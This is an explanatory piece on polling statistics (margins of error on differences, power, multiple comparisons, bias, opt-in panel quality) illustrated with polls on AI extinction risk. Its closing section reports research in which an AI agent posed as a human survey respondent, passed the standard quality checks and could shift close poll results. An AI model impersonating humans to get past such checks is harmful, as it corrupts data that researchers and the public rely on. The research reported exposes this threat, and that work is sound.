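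The argument against relying on the margin of sampling error is strongest for very large samples. The unweighted formula gives a margin of 0.7 percentage points for YouGov's April 2023 poll of 20,810 people, which could make the estimate that 46% were concerned look almost exact. But when Pew increased its opt-in samples from 2,000 to 8,000 people, the average total error of raked estimates fell only from 6.5 to 6.3 points.

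Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that pollsters publish a "total margin of error" that includes the other errors as well. They would take the largest plausible mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, and report its square root. For example, if a poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of 1.6 points and a possible bias of up to 5 points, the total is

√(1.6² + 5²) = 5.2 points.

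With four times as many respondents it would still be 5.1. The 5 is hard to choose because the pollster has to judge how large the bias could be without knowing the true answer. AAPOR's explainer says that nobody can measure these other errors precisely, and that a poll therefore has no measurable overall margin of error.

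## Comparing statements, groups and dates

Most claims people draw from polls are about differences, for example that more voters agree than disagree, that fewer people accept "extinction" than "catastrophe", or that concern has risen since last year. The margin of error printed with a poll applies to a single percentage. The margin on a difference is usually larger, and how much larger depends on whether the two percentages come from the same people.

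If A and B are two measured percentages, then

variance(A − B) = variance(A) + variance(B) − 2 × covariance(A, B).

The covariance is positive if chance tends to move A and B in the same direction and negative if it tends to move them in opposite directions. It is zero for two separate random samples, because who is selected for one sample doesn't affect who is selected for the other.

Pollsters call a difference statistically significant if it is larger than its own 95% margin of error. When there is no true difference, they will still find a significant one about 5% of the time.

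### Agreement against disagreement

Suppose that 300 people judge a statement, and 45% agree, 40% disagree and 15% are neutral. To find the error of the five-point lead, score each person +1 for agreeing, −1 for disagreeing and 0 for neither. The average score is the lead, *p*₁ − *p*₂. Everyone who took a side has a squared score of 1, so the average squared score is *p*₁ + *p*₂. The variance of one person's score is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing by *n* gives

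variance of the lead = [*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²]/*n*.

The variance of the lead here is (0.85 − 0.05²)/300, or about 0.0028. The standard error is 5.3 points and the margin of error is 10.4 points, so the public could be anywhere from 15 points in favour of the statement to 5 points against it. The margin of error on the 45% who agree is only 5.6 points. The margin on the lead is almost twice as large because a sample with too many people who agree usually has too few who disagree, and both errors inflate the lead.

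YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April, found 45% at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race and 38% not concerned. YouGov published the standard deviation of its weights, 0.809 around a mean of one, so Kish's approximation gives a design effect of 1 + 0.809², or 1.65, and an effective sample size of 664. This sample size also reproduces YouGov's published margin of error of 3.8 points. The concerned lead by 7 points with a margin of error of 6.9, which is just significant, but rounding alone could move the lead by up to two points because each figure is the sum of two rounded shares.

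The same formula works for people who changed their minds. In the main round of the AI Impacts poll, 20% of 500 people raised their probability of an AI catastrophe after reading an argument and 15% lowered it. The difference is 5 points with a margin of

1.96 × √[(0.35 − 0.05²)/500] = 5.2 points.

AI Impacts said the arguments pushed people upward "slightly more" than downward. This is accurate for the sample, but the result doesn't quite rule out zero net effect.

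The round with counterarguments had only 40 people, but it gives stronger evidence about the direction of the change. Twenty-one people lowered their probability and 7 raised it. If each of the 28 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 80 polls. The share who lowered their probability was 35 percentage points larger than the share who raised it, but the margin of error on that difference is 24 points, so the size of the shift is much less certain than its direction.

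### Two statements, one group of people

Suppose that 60% of 300 people accept a mild statement and 50% accept a stronger one. People who accept both, or reject both, add nothing to the difference. It comes entirely from the share *u* who accept only the mild statement and the share *v* who accept only the strong one:

variance of the difference = [*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²]/*n*.

This is the same formula as for a lead, with "accepts only the mild statement" in place of "agrees". If the statements nest perfectly, as in a Guttman scale, nobody accepts only the strong one, so *u* is 10%, *v* is zero, and the margin is 3.4 points. The margin grows as more people give inconsistent answers.

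| How the pollster got 60% and 50% | Margin on the 10-point difference |
|---|---|
| Same 300 people, nobody accepts only the strong statement | 3.4 |
| Same 300 people, 5% accept only the strong statement | 4.9 |
| Same 300 people, answers to the two statements unrelated | 7.9 |
| Separate samples of 300 for each statement | 7.9 |

The result is significant in every row, but a five-point difference would be significant only in the first two. Asking the same people about both statements is therefore more precise when their answers are related, which they should be for graded statements. But it also lets people adjust their second answer to fit the first, so some pollsters will prefer separate samples.

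Readers can rarely calculate this margin, because pollsters seldom publish how many people gave each combination of answers. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, for example, concern about AI ending the human race was three points higher than concern about extinction from any cause. With 1,000 respondents and no allowance for weighting, the margin on that gap could be as low as 1.1 points if everyone concerned about extinction from any cause was also concerned about AI. It would be 4.4 points if the answers were unrelated. The three-point gap is significant only if fewer than about 23% of respondents answered the two questions differently. The 23-point gap for nuclear weapons in the same poll is far too large to be due to chance under any of these assumptions.

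### Two versions of a question

A split-sample experiment produces separate groups, so the variances simply add up:

variance of the difference = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂.

YouGov's experiment on a six-month pause in AI development had about 333 people per version. Support was 57% with no arguments and 61% with the supporters' argument. The four-point difference has a standard error of 3.8 points and a margin of error of 7.5 points, so the argument could have lowered support by about 3 points or raised it by more than 11.

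YouGov's conclusion that the wording seemed to have little effect is therefore too strong. The experiment only failed to find an effect.

The chance that a study will find a significant difference, if a true difference of a given size exists, is its statistical power. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To be significant, the measured difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true one in a normal curve, and 80% of a normal curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true difference therefore has to be

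1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors

for the study to find it 80% of the time. This is the smallest detectable difference. For the pause experiment it is 2.80 × 3.8, or about 10.7 points. If the supporters' argument really raised support by four points, the experiment had only an 18% chance of detecting it.

Weighting widens the margin of error further. YouGov published the spread of the weights for three of its polls on AI, which had design effects between about 1.65 and 1.85. With a design effect of 1.7, the margin in the pause experiment would be 9.7 points and the smallest detectable difference about 14 points.

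To show that an effect is small, a pollster needs a confidence interval that fits inside a range too small to matter. The pollster might decide that a difference of up to 3 points either way would not matter. A margin of error of 3 points takes about 2,100 people per version even before weighting, and the interval would still fit only if the measured difference were almost exactly zero.

The drop in support between YouGov's two polls is better established than any effect of wording. Support for the original wording fell from 69% of 20,810 people to 61% of 333. The margin of error on this eight-point drop is 5.3 points without weighting, and about 7 with a design effect of 1.7. Nearly all of that error comes from the group of 333, so the size of the first poll does little to reduce it.

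### YouGov's series on extinction, 2023 to 2026

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about AI ending the human race, so the results can be compared over time. The first poll in the series, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), surveyed 20,810 adults. The late 2024 result comes from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, an article for the marketing site MarketingProfs.

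| Date | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
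| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

In mid-2025 YouGov reported that concern had increased since March, from 37% to 43%. Both polls had a published margin of about 4 points. Margins combine like standard errors, so the margin on the change is

√(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points.

The six-point rise is barely statistically significant. Using the actual percentages instead of 50% lowers the margin of error to 5.5 points, but the percentages are rounded, so the rise could have been as small as five points, which is within that margin.

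Alone, this would be weak evidence that opinion had changed, but the other polls make it much stronger. The two low results from late 2024 and March 2025 combine to about 36.5%, and the two that followed combine to about 44%. The rise is therefore about 7.5 points, with a margin of error of 3.8 points (assuming a design effect of 1.7 for the poll Nanji reported). The earlier decline is also clear, since concern was nine points lower in March 2025 than in the very large poll of April 2023, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

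The first and last rows alone would suggest that nothing changed in three years. Comparing consecutive polls would show only one significant change, the rise between March and June 2025, because each step of the decline was too small for polls of this size to detect.

The share answering "not sure" rose from 13% in the first poll to 18% in 2026. Among people who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023, 43% in March 2025 and 54% in 2026. The dip looks deeper when "not sure" answers are excluded, but concern still falls and then recovers.

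The margins of error account only for differences in the sample, but the population surveyed and the preceding questions also changed between polls. The April poll of 20,810 and the November 2023 poll covered adults, while most later polls covered adult citizens. In the published order for March 2024, YouGov asked about extinction right after asking whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In March 2025, the extinction question followed one about people losing work to AI. By 2026, it followed questions about AI content that encourages self-harm and about trusting AI with decisions on deadly force. Those subjects could have made respondents more anxious, although concern had already reached 43% nine months earlier.

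A pollster can measure change more precisely by interviewing the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this in 2026, when 1,241 of the 1,330 people in its spring survey (93%) also took part in the summer one. The 12-point rise in opposition to local data centres would have a margin of error of about 4.9 points if the two samples had been separate. If each person's two answers had a correlation of 0.6, reinterviewing would reduce the margin to about 3.2 points. So few people dropped out that their absence can't have distorted the change much. But taking part in a survey about AI may lead people to pay more attention to the subject, and their views would then change differently from the public's.

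### Liberals and conservatives

In September 2026 YouGov reported that concern about AI ending humanity had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, while among conservatives it had gone from 45% to 44%. The margins of error depend on how many liberals and conservatives YouGov interviewed. A May poll, CBS News/YouGov (2026), is a reasonable guide to each group's share of the public. Its weighted sample of 2,060 included 556 liberals (27%) and 643 conservatives (31%). At those shares, a poll of 1,100 people would include about 300 liberals and 340 conservatives. The table assumes polls of 1,100 in both years, with a design effect of 1.7.

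| Comparison | Difference in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, 2023 to 2026 | +19 | 10 |
| Conservatives, 2023 to 2026 | −1 | 10 |
| Liberals' change minus conservatives' change | 20 | 14 |
| Conservatives minus liberals, 2023 | 3 | 10 |
| Liberals minus conservatives, 2026 | 17 | 10 |

Liberals almost certainly became more concerned. If the 2023 figures come from the poll of 20,810 people, the margin of error on that increase is only about 7 points. The evidence that conservatives' concern did not change is much weaker, because the data would also fit a rise of 8 points.

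To show that the two groups moved differently, a pollster has to test the difference between the two changes, in the third row, and not just find that one change is significant and the other isn't. Suppose concern had risen by 10 points among liberals and 5 among conservatives, each with a margin of error of 9 points. Only the liberals' rise would be significant, and a headline might report that only liberals had grown more worried. But the difference between the rises would be 5 points with a margin of almost 13, which is no evidence that the groups moved differently. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this mistake in 2006. In YouGov's actual figures, the difference between the changes is significant, though less clearly than the 19-point rise suggests.

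A real change among liberals can occur without any individual changing their mind, because people can start or stop calling themselves liberal. If worried moderates had begun to describe themselves as liberal, for example, concern in the group would have risen. YouGov's published weighting for its spring 2026 poll included party identification and past votes, but not ideology, so the weights would not fully correct for such movement.

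### Many statements and many groups

If a pollster makes 20 independent comparisons and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Polls on AI easily reach this number. YouGov's spring 2026 tables break down each answer by gender, age, race, education, party, 2024 vote, income and region, which makes 23 columns besides the total. The groups overlap, so these are not 23 independent tests, but a reader who searches the columns for the largest change will usually find one that looks meaningful.

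One question asked respondents how they felt about advances in AI and let them select any of several feelings. The share selecting "concerned" was 47% in both March 2025 and spring 2026, but responses differed greatly by age group.

| Age | March 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 39% | +10 | 10 |
| 30–44 | 34% | 45% | +11 | 12 |
| 45–64 | 54% | 50% | −4 | 10 |
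| 65 and over | 66% | 53% | −13 | 12 |

Younger people seem to have become more concerned and older people less so. However, only one of the four changes is clearly larger than its margin of error, and with so many feelings and groups to compare, a few such changes would turn up by chance. Answers to another question offer some support. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 26% to 44% among the under-30s and fell from 54% to 44% among those aged 65 and over. But the same people answered both questions, so an unusual group of young respondents in either poll would distort both results. A new poll would avoid this problem and be much better evidence than another question from the same polls.

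The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 15 comparisons, each result has to pass a threshold of 0.33%, and every margin of error grows by half. YouGov asked about 15 possible effects of AI, such as deepfakes and loss of privacy, in both March 2025 and spring 2026. The share "very concerned" rose for 13 of them and fell for two. The uncorrected margin on each change is about 6 points, because in 2026 each respondent saw only ten of the 15. Only the rises in concern about a decline in human oversight (from 47% to 57%) and about mental health (from 33% to 43%) exceeded it. The correction widens the margin to about 9 points, which both rises still narrowly exceed.

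The correction is strict and can hide real changes. Most of the other 11 rises were too small to be significant when tested individually, but all 15 worries rose, by about four points on average. A general rise in concern about AI is a more natural explanation than 15 separate chance increases. However, respondents who worry about one effect tend to worry about the others, so the 15 results are not independent evidence.

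The 19-point rise among liberals is also larger than the corrected margin of error. Under the same assumptions, that margin would be 16 points even if YouGov had checked 23 groups and written about the one that changed most.

### Why significant results from small samples exaggerate

In a small study, a measured difference must be large to be statistically significant. In the pause experiment, it had to reach about 7.5 points. If the true effect was 4 points, every significant result in the right direction would have overstated it by a factor of at least 1.9. In 2014 Andrew Gelman and the biostatistician John Carlin proposed that researchers calculate both this exaggeration and how often a significant result would have the wrong sign, along with statistical power. A result with the wrong sign could, for example, show an argument for a pause reducing support when it increases it.

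The table does this for an experiment with the same standard error as YouGov's, 3.8 points.

| True difference | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant results | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8% | 9.1 points | 4.6 times |
| 4 points | 18% | 9.5 points | 2.4 times |
| 8 points | 56% | 10.7 points | 1.3 times |
| 11 points | 82% | 12.2 points | 1.1 times |

The average significant result is between 9 and 12 points in every row, so readers can learn little from its size about whether the true effect is 2 points or 8. If the true effect were 2 points, about 8% of the significant results would also have the wrong sign.

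The exaggeration comes from selective reporting. If pollsters published every result, the estimates that were too high would balance those that were too low. But a significant effect of wording makes a better article than a null result, so readers mostly see the results that someone thought worth reporting. Repeating the study is the best remedy, because the new result has not been selected for being large.

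YouGov's mid-2025 article highlighted four of the 15 worries in its March survey for which the share of people "very concerned" had risen. Each rise was five points, within the margin of error of about 5.6 points, so none was significant by itself. If YouGov had picked worries whose figures were high by chance, those figures should have fallen back in the next poll.

| Worry | March 2025 | June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
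|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 63% |
| Dependency on technology | 45% | 50% | 49% |
| Loss of human creativity and drive | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| Fewer face-to-face interactions | 41% | 46% | 47% |

They did not fall back. A sample with unusually low concern in March 2025 could still explain part of the rise, since all four comparisons start from it.

AI Impacts' ranking of its arguments would be much less likely to hold up in a repeat survey, because the differences between them may be due to chance. The arguments that did most to raise people's probabilities were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people with bad values gaining power. Arguments about dangerous new agents ranked lower, and an appeal to expert opinion came last. One reader plausibly suggested that the appeal backfired because it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and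 most people had started with a higher number. However, 500 people divided among eleven arguments is only about 45 each. If all eleven had been equally persuasive, the net share of people moving upward would still have differed by an average of about 28 points between the best argument and the worst.

### How many respondents a comparison needs

The table gives the smallest difference, in percentage points, that a poll would detect 80% of the time, assuming results near 50%, a 5% false-alarm rate and no weighting. The figures for the lead assume that 15% of respondents are neutral. The figures for two statements put to the same people assume that 20% accept one and reject the other. A design effect of 1.7 would make every figure about 30% higher.

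| Respondents (per group, if there are two) | Two separate groups, versions or dates | Lead of agree over disagree | Two statements, same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 26 | 13 |
| 300 | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| 500 | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

A pollster with 1,000 respondents who wants to compare agreement with statements about "catastrophe" and "extinction" could show everyone both statements and detect a difference as small as 4 points. Showing each statement to a random half would raise the smallest detectable difference to 9 points, but respondents couldn't adjust their answer about extinction to match the one they had just given about a catastrophe. Detecting a 4-point difference with this split design would take about 5,000 respondents.

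## Who answers an online poll

A larger sample brings a poll closer to the opinions of the people the pollster can reach who agree to answer. If those people differ from the rest of the public, extra interviews make the estimate more precise but don't correct the error this difference causes.

The difference doesn't have to be large. Suppose that exactly half of all adults worry about AI, and that a poll has a response rate of about 7.4%, like AP-NORC's in July 2026. If 8.1% of the worried adults answer but only 6.7% of the others do, the share of respondents who are worried will be

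8.1 / (8.1 + 6.7) = 55%.

The poll is five points too high, and ten times as many interviews would give 55% again.

### Bias and variance

The bias of a polling method is the average result it would give over many repetitions minus the true figure. Call the true figure *p*, the average result *m* and the result of one poll *x*. The error of that poll is

*x* − *p* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *p*),

where *x* − *m* is random error and *m* − *p* is the bias. Squaring both sides gives

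(*x* − *p*)² = (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *p*) + (*m* − *p*)².

Over many polls *x* − *m* averages zero, so the middle term disappears and the average is

mean squared error = variance + bias².

With 1,000 respondents, the variance in the example is 55 × 45 / 1,000, or about 2.5 squared percentage points, and the squared bias is 25. Bias therefore makes up about 91% of the mean squared error. The typical error below is the square root of the mean squared error.

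| Respondents | Variance | Squared bias | Typical error in points | 95% intervals that contain the true 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8 | 25 | 7.1 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 25 | 5.2 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 25 | 5.0 | Almost none |

An unbiased random sample of 100 people would also have a mean squared error of 25 (50 × 50 / 100). This pollster could not get a lower error even by interviewing everyone willing to answer.

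A constant bias cancels out when a pollster compares two dates. If YouGov's panel overstated concern about AI by five points every year, the changes in its series since 2023 would still be correct. Trends from one panel can therefore be more trustworthy than the percentages, as long as the panel's makeup doesn't change.

### One statement in four samples

Researchers have put the CAIS statement, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, to four different groups. Rethink Priorities recruited American adults on the online platform Prolific and adjusted the results to match the population. YouGov interviewed voters for AIPI. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) surveyed students at Harvard University. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a talk Soares gave there.

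| Group | Date | Respondents | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Rethink Priorities) | June 2023 | 2,407 | 59% |
| US voters (YouGov for AIPI) | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | April 2024 | 273 | About 40% |
| Audience of a talk on extinction from AI | March 2026 | 89 | 93% before, 96% after |

Chance cannot explain the 11-point gap between the two national polls, since the margin on that difference would be about 3.5 points if both were simple random samples. Part of the gap could arise because one poll interviewed voters, who tend to be older than other adults, and Rethink Priorities estimated that people aged 18 to 24 disagreed most. But it also estimated majority support in every age group, so leaving out some young people can't raise the total by much. The two polls also drew on different panels and asked different questions beforehand.

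The share of respondents who take no side can affect such comparisons. In Public First's British poll, *AI Safety*, 48% agreed with the statement, 12% disagreed and 40% chose neither side. Agreement was 11 points lower than in Rethink Priorities' poll, but the lead of agreement over disagreement was slightly larger (36 points against 33) because so many respondents took no side.

The Harvard undergraduates received the survey through a student newsletter and their residences' mailing lists, and 100 respondents chosen at random won $10 gift cards. Of the 326 who answered, Hirabayashi and colleagues excluded 53 for failing an attention check. The check was the statement "I have been abducted by an alien", followed by an instruction to choose the second option, "disagree". A student who read only the statement and sincerely chose "strongly disagree" would have failed.

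Computer science students were overrepresented among respondents, and students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree with the statement. The share of all undergraduates who agree may therefore be below 40%. The sample matched the college on gender and year of study, but a sample can match on those traits and still differ on others that affect agreement.

### The Harvard talk

The event took place on 11 March 2026. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. People answered an anonymous poll on their phones or computers before and after the event.

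About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates. About half worked outside academia, and 13 were retired. They had come after seeing publicity aimed mainly at Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and subscribers to the Harvard Book Store's mailing list.

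Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, an increase of two people, from 83 to 85. The change was larger among those who already agreed, as the share who "strongly" agreed rose from 73% to 85%. The statistical test, which counts movement along the whole scale, gave a *p*-value of 0.004.

Changes in people's estimates of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

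| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about it.) The pattern is plausible, since newcomers have more to learn from a talk, but the groups are tiny. The 60% in the top row is nine people, with a Wilson interval from 36% to 80%. The 20% of experts is two people, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a downward trend among experts weak. They also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people impressed by the talk might have felt they had known little beforehand.

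Average confidence in these estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident too. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. However, someone who wanted to please the speaker could have raised both answers, and no comparison group answered twice without hearing the talk.

The results describe only some of the people who attended. The 83 who agreed beforehand were 46% of the roughly 180 attendees. The others surely did not all disagree, but the matched answers can't rule that out.

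### What the sample, the date and the setting contribute

Before the talk, agreement was already 53 points higher in the audience than among the undergraduates two years earlier, so the talk can't have caused any of that gap. At most, it caused the three-point rise that followed.

Kestin and Soares suggest that support for prioritising AI risk may have grown as the technology advanced. As a rough measure of that growth, concern about AI ending the human race rose by six points in YouGov's national series between March 2024 and the poll three weeks after the talk. If agreement with the CAIS statement rose by the same amount, the difference in dates would explain about a ninth of the gap.

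Most of the rest probably comes from who chose to attend. If 59% of a community agrees with the statement, an audience drawn from it will be 93% in agreement when those who agree are about nine times as likely to come:

(0.93/0.07) / (0.59/0.41) = 9.2.

The ratio would have to be about 20 for a community like the undergraduates, where 40% agreed. Neither ratio is implausible for an evening lecture about human extinction.

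The setting may also have contributed, since people were sitting among others who had come for the same subject and knew from the event's title what they were about to hear. The organisers could have separated the effect of the setting from the effect of who chose to attend by emailing the question to a random sample of the bookstore's list some weeks earlier and asking recipients whether they planned to attend.

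### Quotas, weights and poststratification

Pollsters can use quotas to correct an opt-in sample while the poll is running. They decide in advance how many young men or college graduates to include, and turn away further members of a group once it is full. Quotas control how many people in each group answer, but not which members of the group do.

Weighting corrects the sample afterwards, as in the earlier example with too many men. It becomes difficult with many traits. Six age groups, two sexes, five categories each for race, income and education, three for party, and 51 states and districts would produce 229,500 combinations. Most of them would be empty in a sample of 2,407. A pollster can match the total for each trait separately, or use multilevel regression with poststratification, usually known as MRP. Rethink Priorities used MRP for the CAIS statement in four steps:

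1. It recruited 2,503 adults on Prolific and kept the 2,407 who consented, answered the questions and passed the attention checks.
2. It fitted a multilevel regression, a statistical model of how answers varied with age, sex, race, household income, education, party and state. The model also included each state's Republican vote share in 2020.
3. It used the model to predict the answers of every combination of these traits, including combinations with few or no respondents.
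4. It weighted each prediction by the number of American adults with that combination and added them up.

The word "multilevel" refers to how the model treats small groups. It combines a group's own result with what the rest of the data would predict for that group, and the weight on the group's own result is roughly

*n* / (*n* + *k*),

where *n* is the number of respondents in the group and *k* is the variance of individual answers divided by the variance between groups. Suppose that six of eight respondents in a small state agree, the model would otherwise predict 59%, and true state figures typically lie within five points of such predictions. Then *k* is about 0.24/0.05², or 96, and the weight is 8/104, or 0.08. The estimate for the state is about 60%, not the 75% in the sample. With 400 respondents the weight would be 0.81 and the estimate 72%.

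The invented example below shows the final step with only two traits.

| Group | Share of sample | Share of population | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 35% | 10% | 50% |
| Under 40, no degree | 25% | 20% | 56% |
| 40 and over, degree | 25% | 25% | 58% |
| 40 and over, no degree | 15% | 45% | 64% |

Weighting the predictions by the sample shares gives 55.6%. Weighting them by the population shares gives 59.5%, so the correction adds about four points.

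### What correction can't fix

All these methods assume that panel members answer like other people with the same recorded traits. If members in every row of the example were five points more likely to agree than non-members, the corrected figure would still be 59.5%, but the public's true figure would be about 54.5%. Pollsters could not detect this error from the sample, because it contains no non-members.

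People who take surveys for money spend a lot of time online, so their views on AI risk may differ somewhat from those of the general public. They may have read more about the dangers of AI, or they may use it more and fear it less. Adjusting for age and education does not remove either effect.

Rethink Priorities checked part of this problem by recalculating its results with weights that included how often people used the internet. The results barely changed. An online poll can't reach people who are never online, but they made up only about 7% of American adults in 2021. If none of them agreed with the statement, agreement would fall from 59% to 55% (0.93 × 59%), and if all of them did, it would rise to 62%. The check doesn't measure the effect of missing the far larger number of people who use the internet every day but would never join a survey panel.

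The interval published with an MRP estimate depends on the same assumption. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, adds that the model must be correct.

### How accurate are opt-in panels?

No census records what people believe about extinction, so researchers cannot check a poll on AI risk against the true figures, but they can test the same panels on questions with known answers. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compared survey results with government data on 28 subjects, such as employment, health and voting. The surveys covered 29,937 American adults, about 5,000 from each of three opt-in sources and three probability panels.

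| Average error in points | Opt-in samples | Probability panels |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, 28 subjects | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Ages 18 to 29, 25 subjects | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Hispanic adults, 25 subjects | 10.8 | 3.6 |

A simple random sample of 5,000 would have an average error of about 0.6 points at most, so nearly all of the 5.8-point error is bias. Pew weighted all six samples the same way, so the difference in error must come from who was in each sample and how they answered.

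The size of the error depended heavily on the subject. Opt-in samples overestimated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 percentage points and the share receiving Social Security by 15, according to Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. Yet they estimated candidates' shares of the 2020 presidential vote accurately, as did the probability panels. A panel's accuracy in elections is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on other subjects.

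All three probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, even though Pew had weighted for volunteering and voter registration. People who accept a mailed invitation to join a panel seem to be more civically engaged than others of the same age and education. They may also follow news about AI more closely.

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 American state-level races with the election results. The typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most published margins implied. The 95% intervals, calculated as if each poll were a simple random sample, contained the actual result in only 73% of polls on Senate races, 74% on governors' races and 88% on presidential races.

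To separate bias from variance, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used the fact that several pollsters had covered each race. Their model gives every poll in a race the same bias, and gives each poll a random error with variance

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + τ²,

where τ² is whatever variance the simple formula misses, for instance because of weighting. The shared bias averaged about two points in one direction or the other. Averaging ten polls would cut the random variance to a tenth but leave those two points untouched.

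Polls on AI risk could be more or less accurate than election polls. Their pollsters don't have to guess who will vote, but they also never get an election result that exposes a mistake. If the real margins of error in these polls are also about twice the stated ones, the 63% in Politico's poll who saw at least a moderate risk would still be a majority, but the 53% in the 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll who thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity might not be.

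### Careless and bogus answers

Some respondents want only the payment and click through the questions as fast as possible. Pew found that 8% of the people in its opt-in samples answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability panels. Among opt-in respondents who said they were under 30, the share was 15%.

These respondents distort results in the same way as acquiescence, so rare beliefs again suffer most. If 3% of young adults really hold a belief and 15% of a sample say yes to everything, the poll will report

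15% + 0.85 × 3% = 18%.

In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center asked the question with the same wording on its probability panel and found 3% (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). The opt-in estimate was also far off for a fairly common opinion, putting opposition to legal abortion among young adults at 48%, compared with 23% on Pew's panel.

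In one experiment, Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of those under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic. The true shares round to zero. Pew suspects that bogus respondents claim to belong to groups pollsters are looking for to get past screening questions, which makes the results for those groups unreliable.

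The same error can affect poll estimates of extreme beliefs about AI. If 8% of a sample always chose a high option, Rethink Priorities could have found its 9% for extinction within ten years even if the true figure were only 1%. The 9% was probably much less inflated than that, because Rethink Priorities screens respondents with attention checks, but a reader can't tell how much it was inflated.

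Insincere answers are less likely to account for large differences between groups, such as the age gap in YouGov's second poll of April 2023, in which 60% of adults under 30 said they were concerned, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. If 15% of the young respondents had insincerely said they were concerned about everything, 53% of the remaining young respondents (45/85) would have been concerned. That would reduce the gap from 30 points to 23, if all the older respondents were sincere.

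Fraudulent responses can also create an apparent trend. A 2024 YouGov poll for the Bible Society, a British charity, found that 12% of people attended church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, attendance appeared to have risen from 4% to 16%, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). YouGov now attributes part of the rise to fraudulent respondents, who were concentrated in the groups the Bible Society's report had emphasised (*Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*). YouGov had failed to switch on some of its quality controls, as Langer recounts. The Bible Society withdrew the report in March 2026.

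The British Social Attitudes survey, which selects addresses at random, had found no such rise. Pew Research Center reports that 8% of the survey's 18- to 34-year-olds were churchgoing Christians in 2018 and 6% in 2024. There is no evidence of a similar failure in YouGov's American polls on AI. But the case shows that a bias can change between two polls by the same company, so that it no longer cancels out when the polls are compared.

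### Answers generated by AI

In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a paper in the journal *PNAS* about an AI agent he had built to take surveys. The agent gave coherent answers and passed the usual checks. Westwood concludes in the abstract, available in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response".

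Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*. Those races were very close. If 500 of 1,000 people agree with a statement about AI, adding 52 fake agreements raises the result only from 50% to 52.5%.

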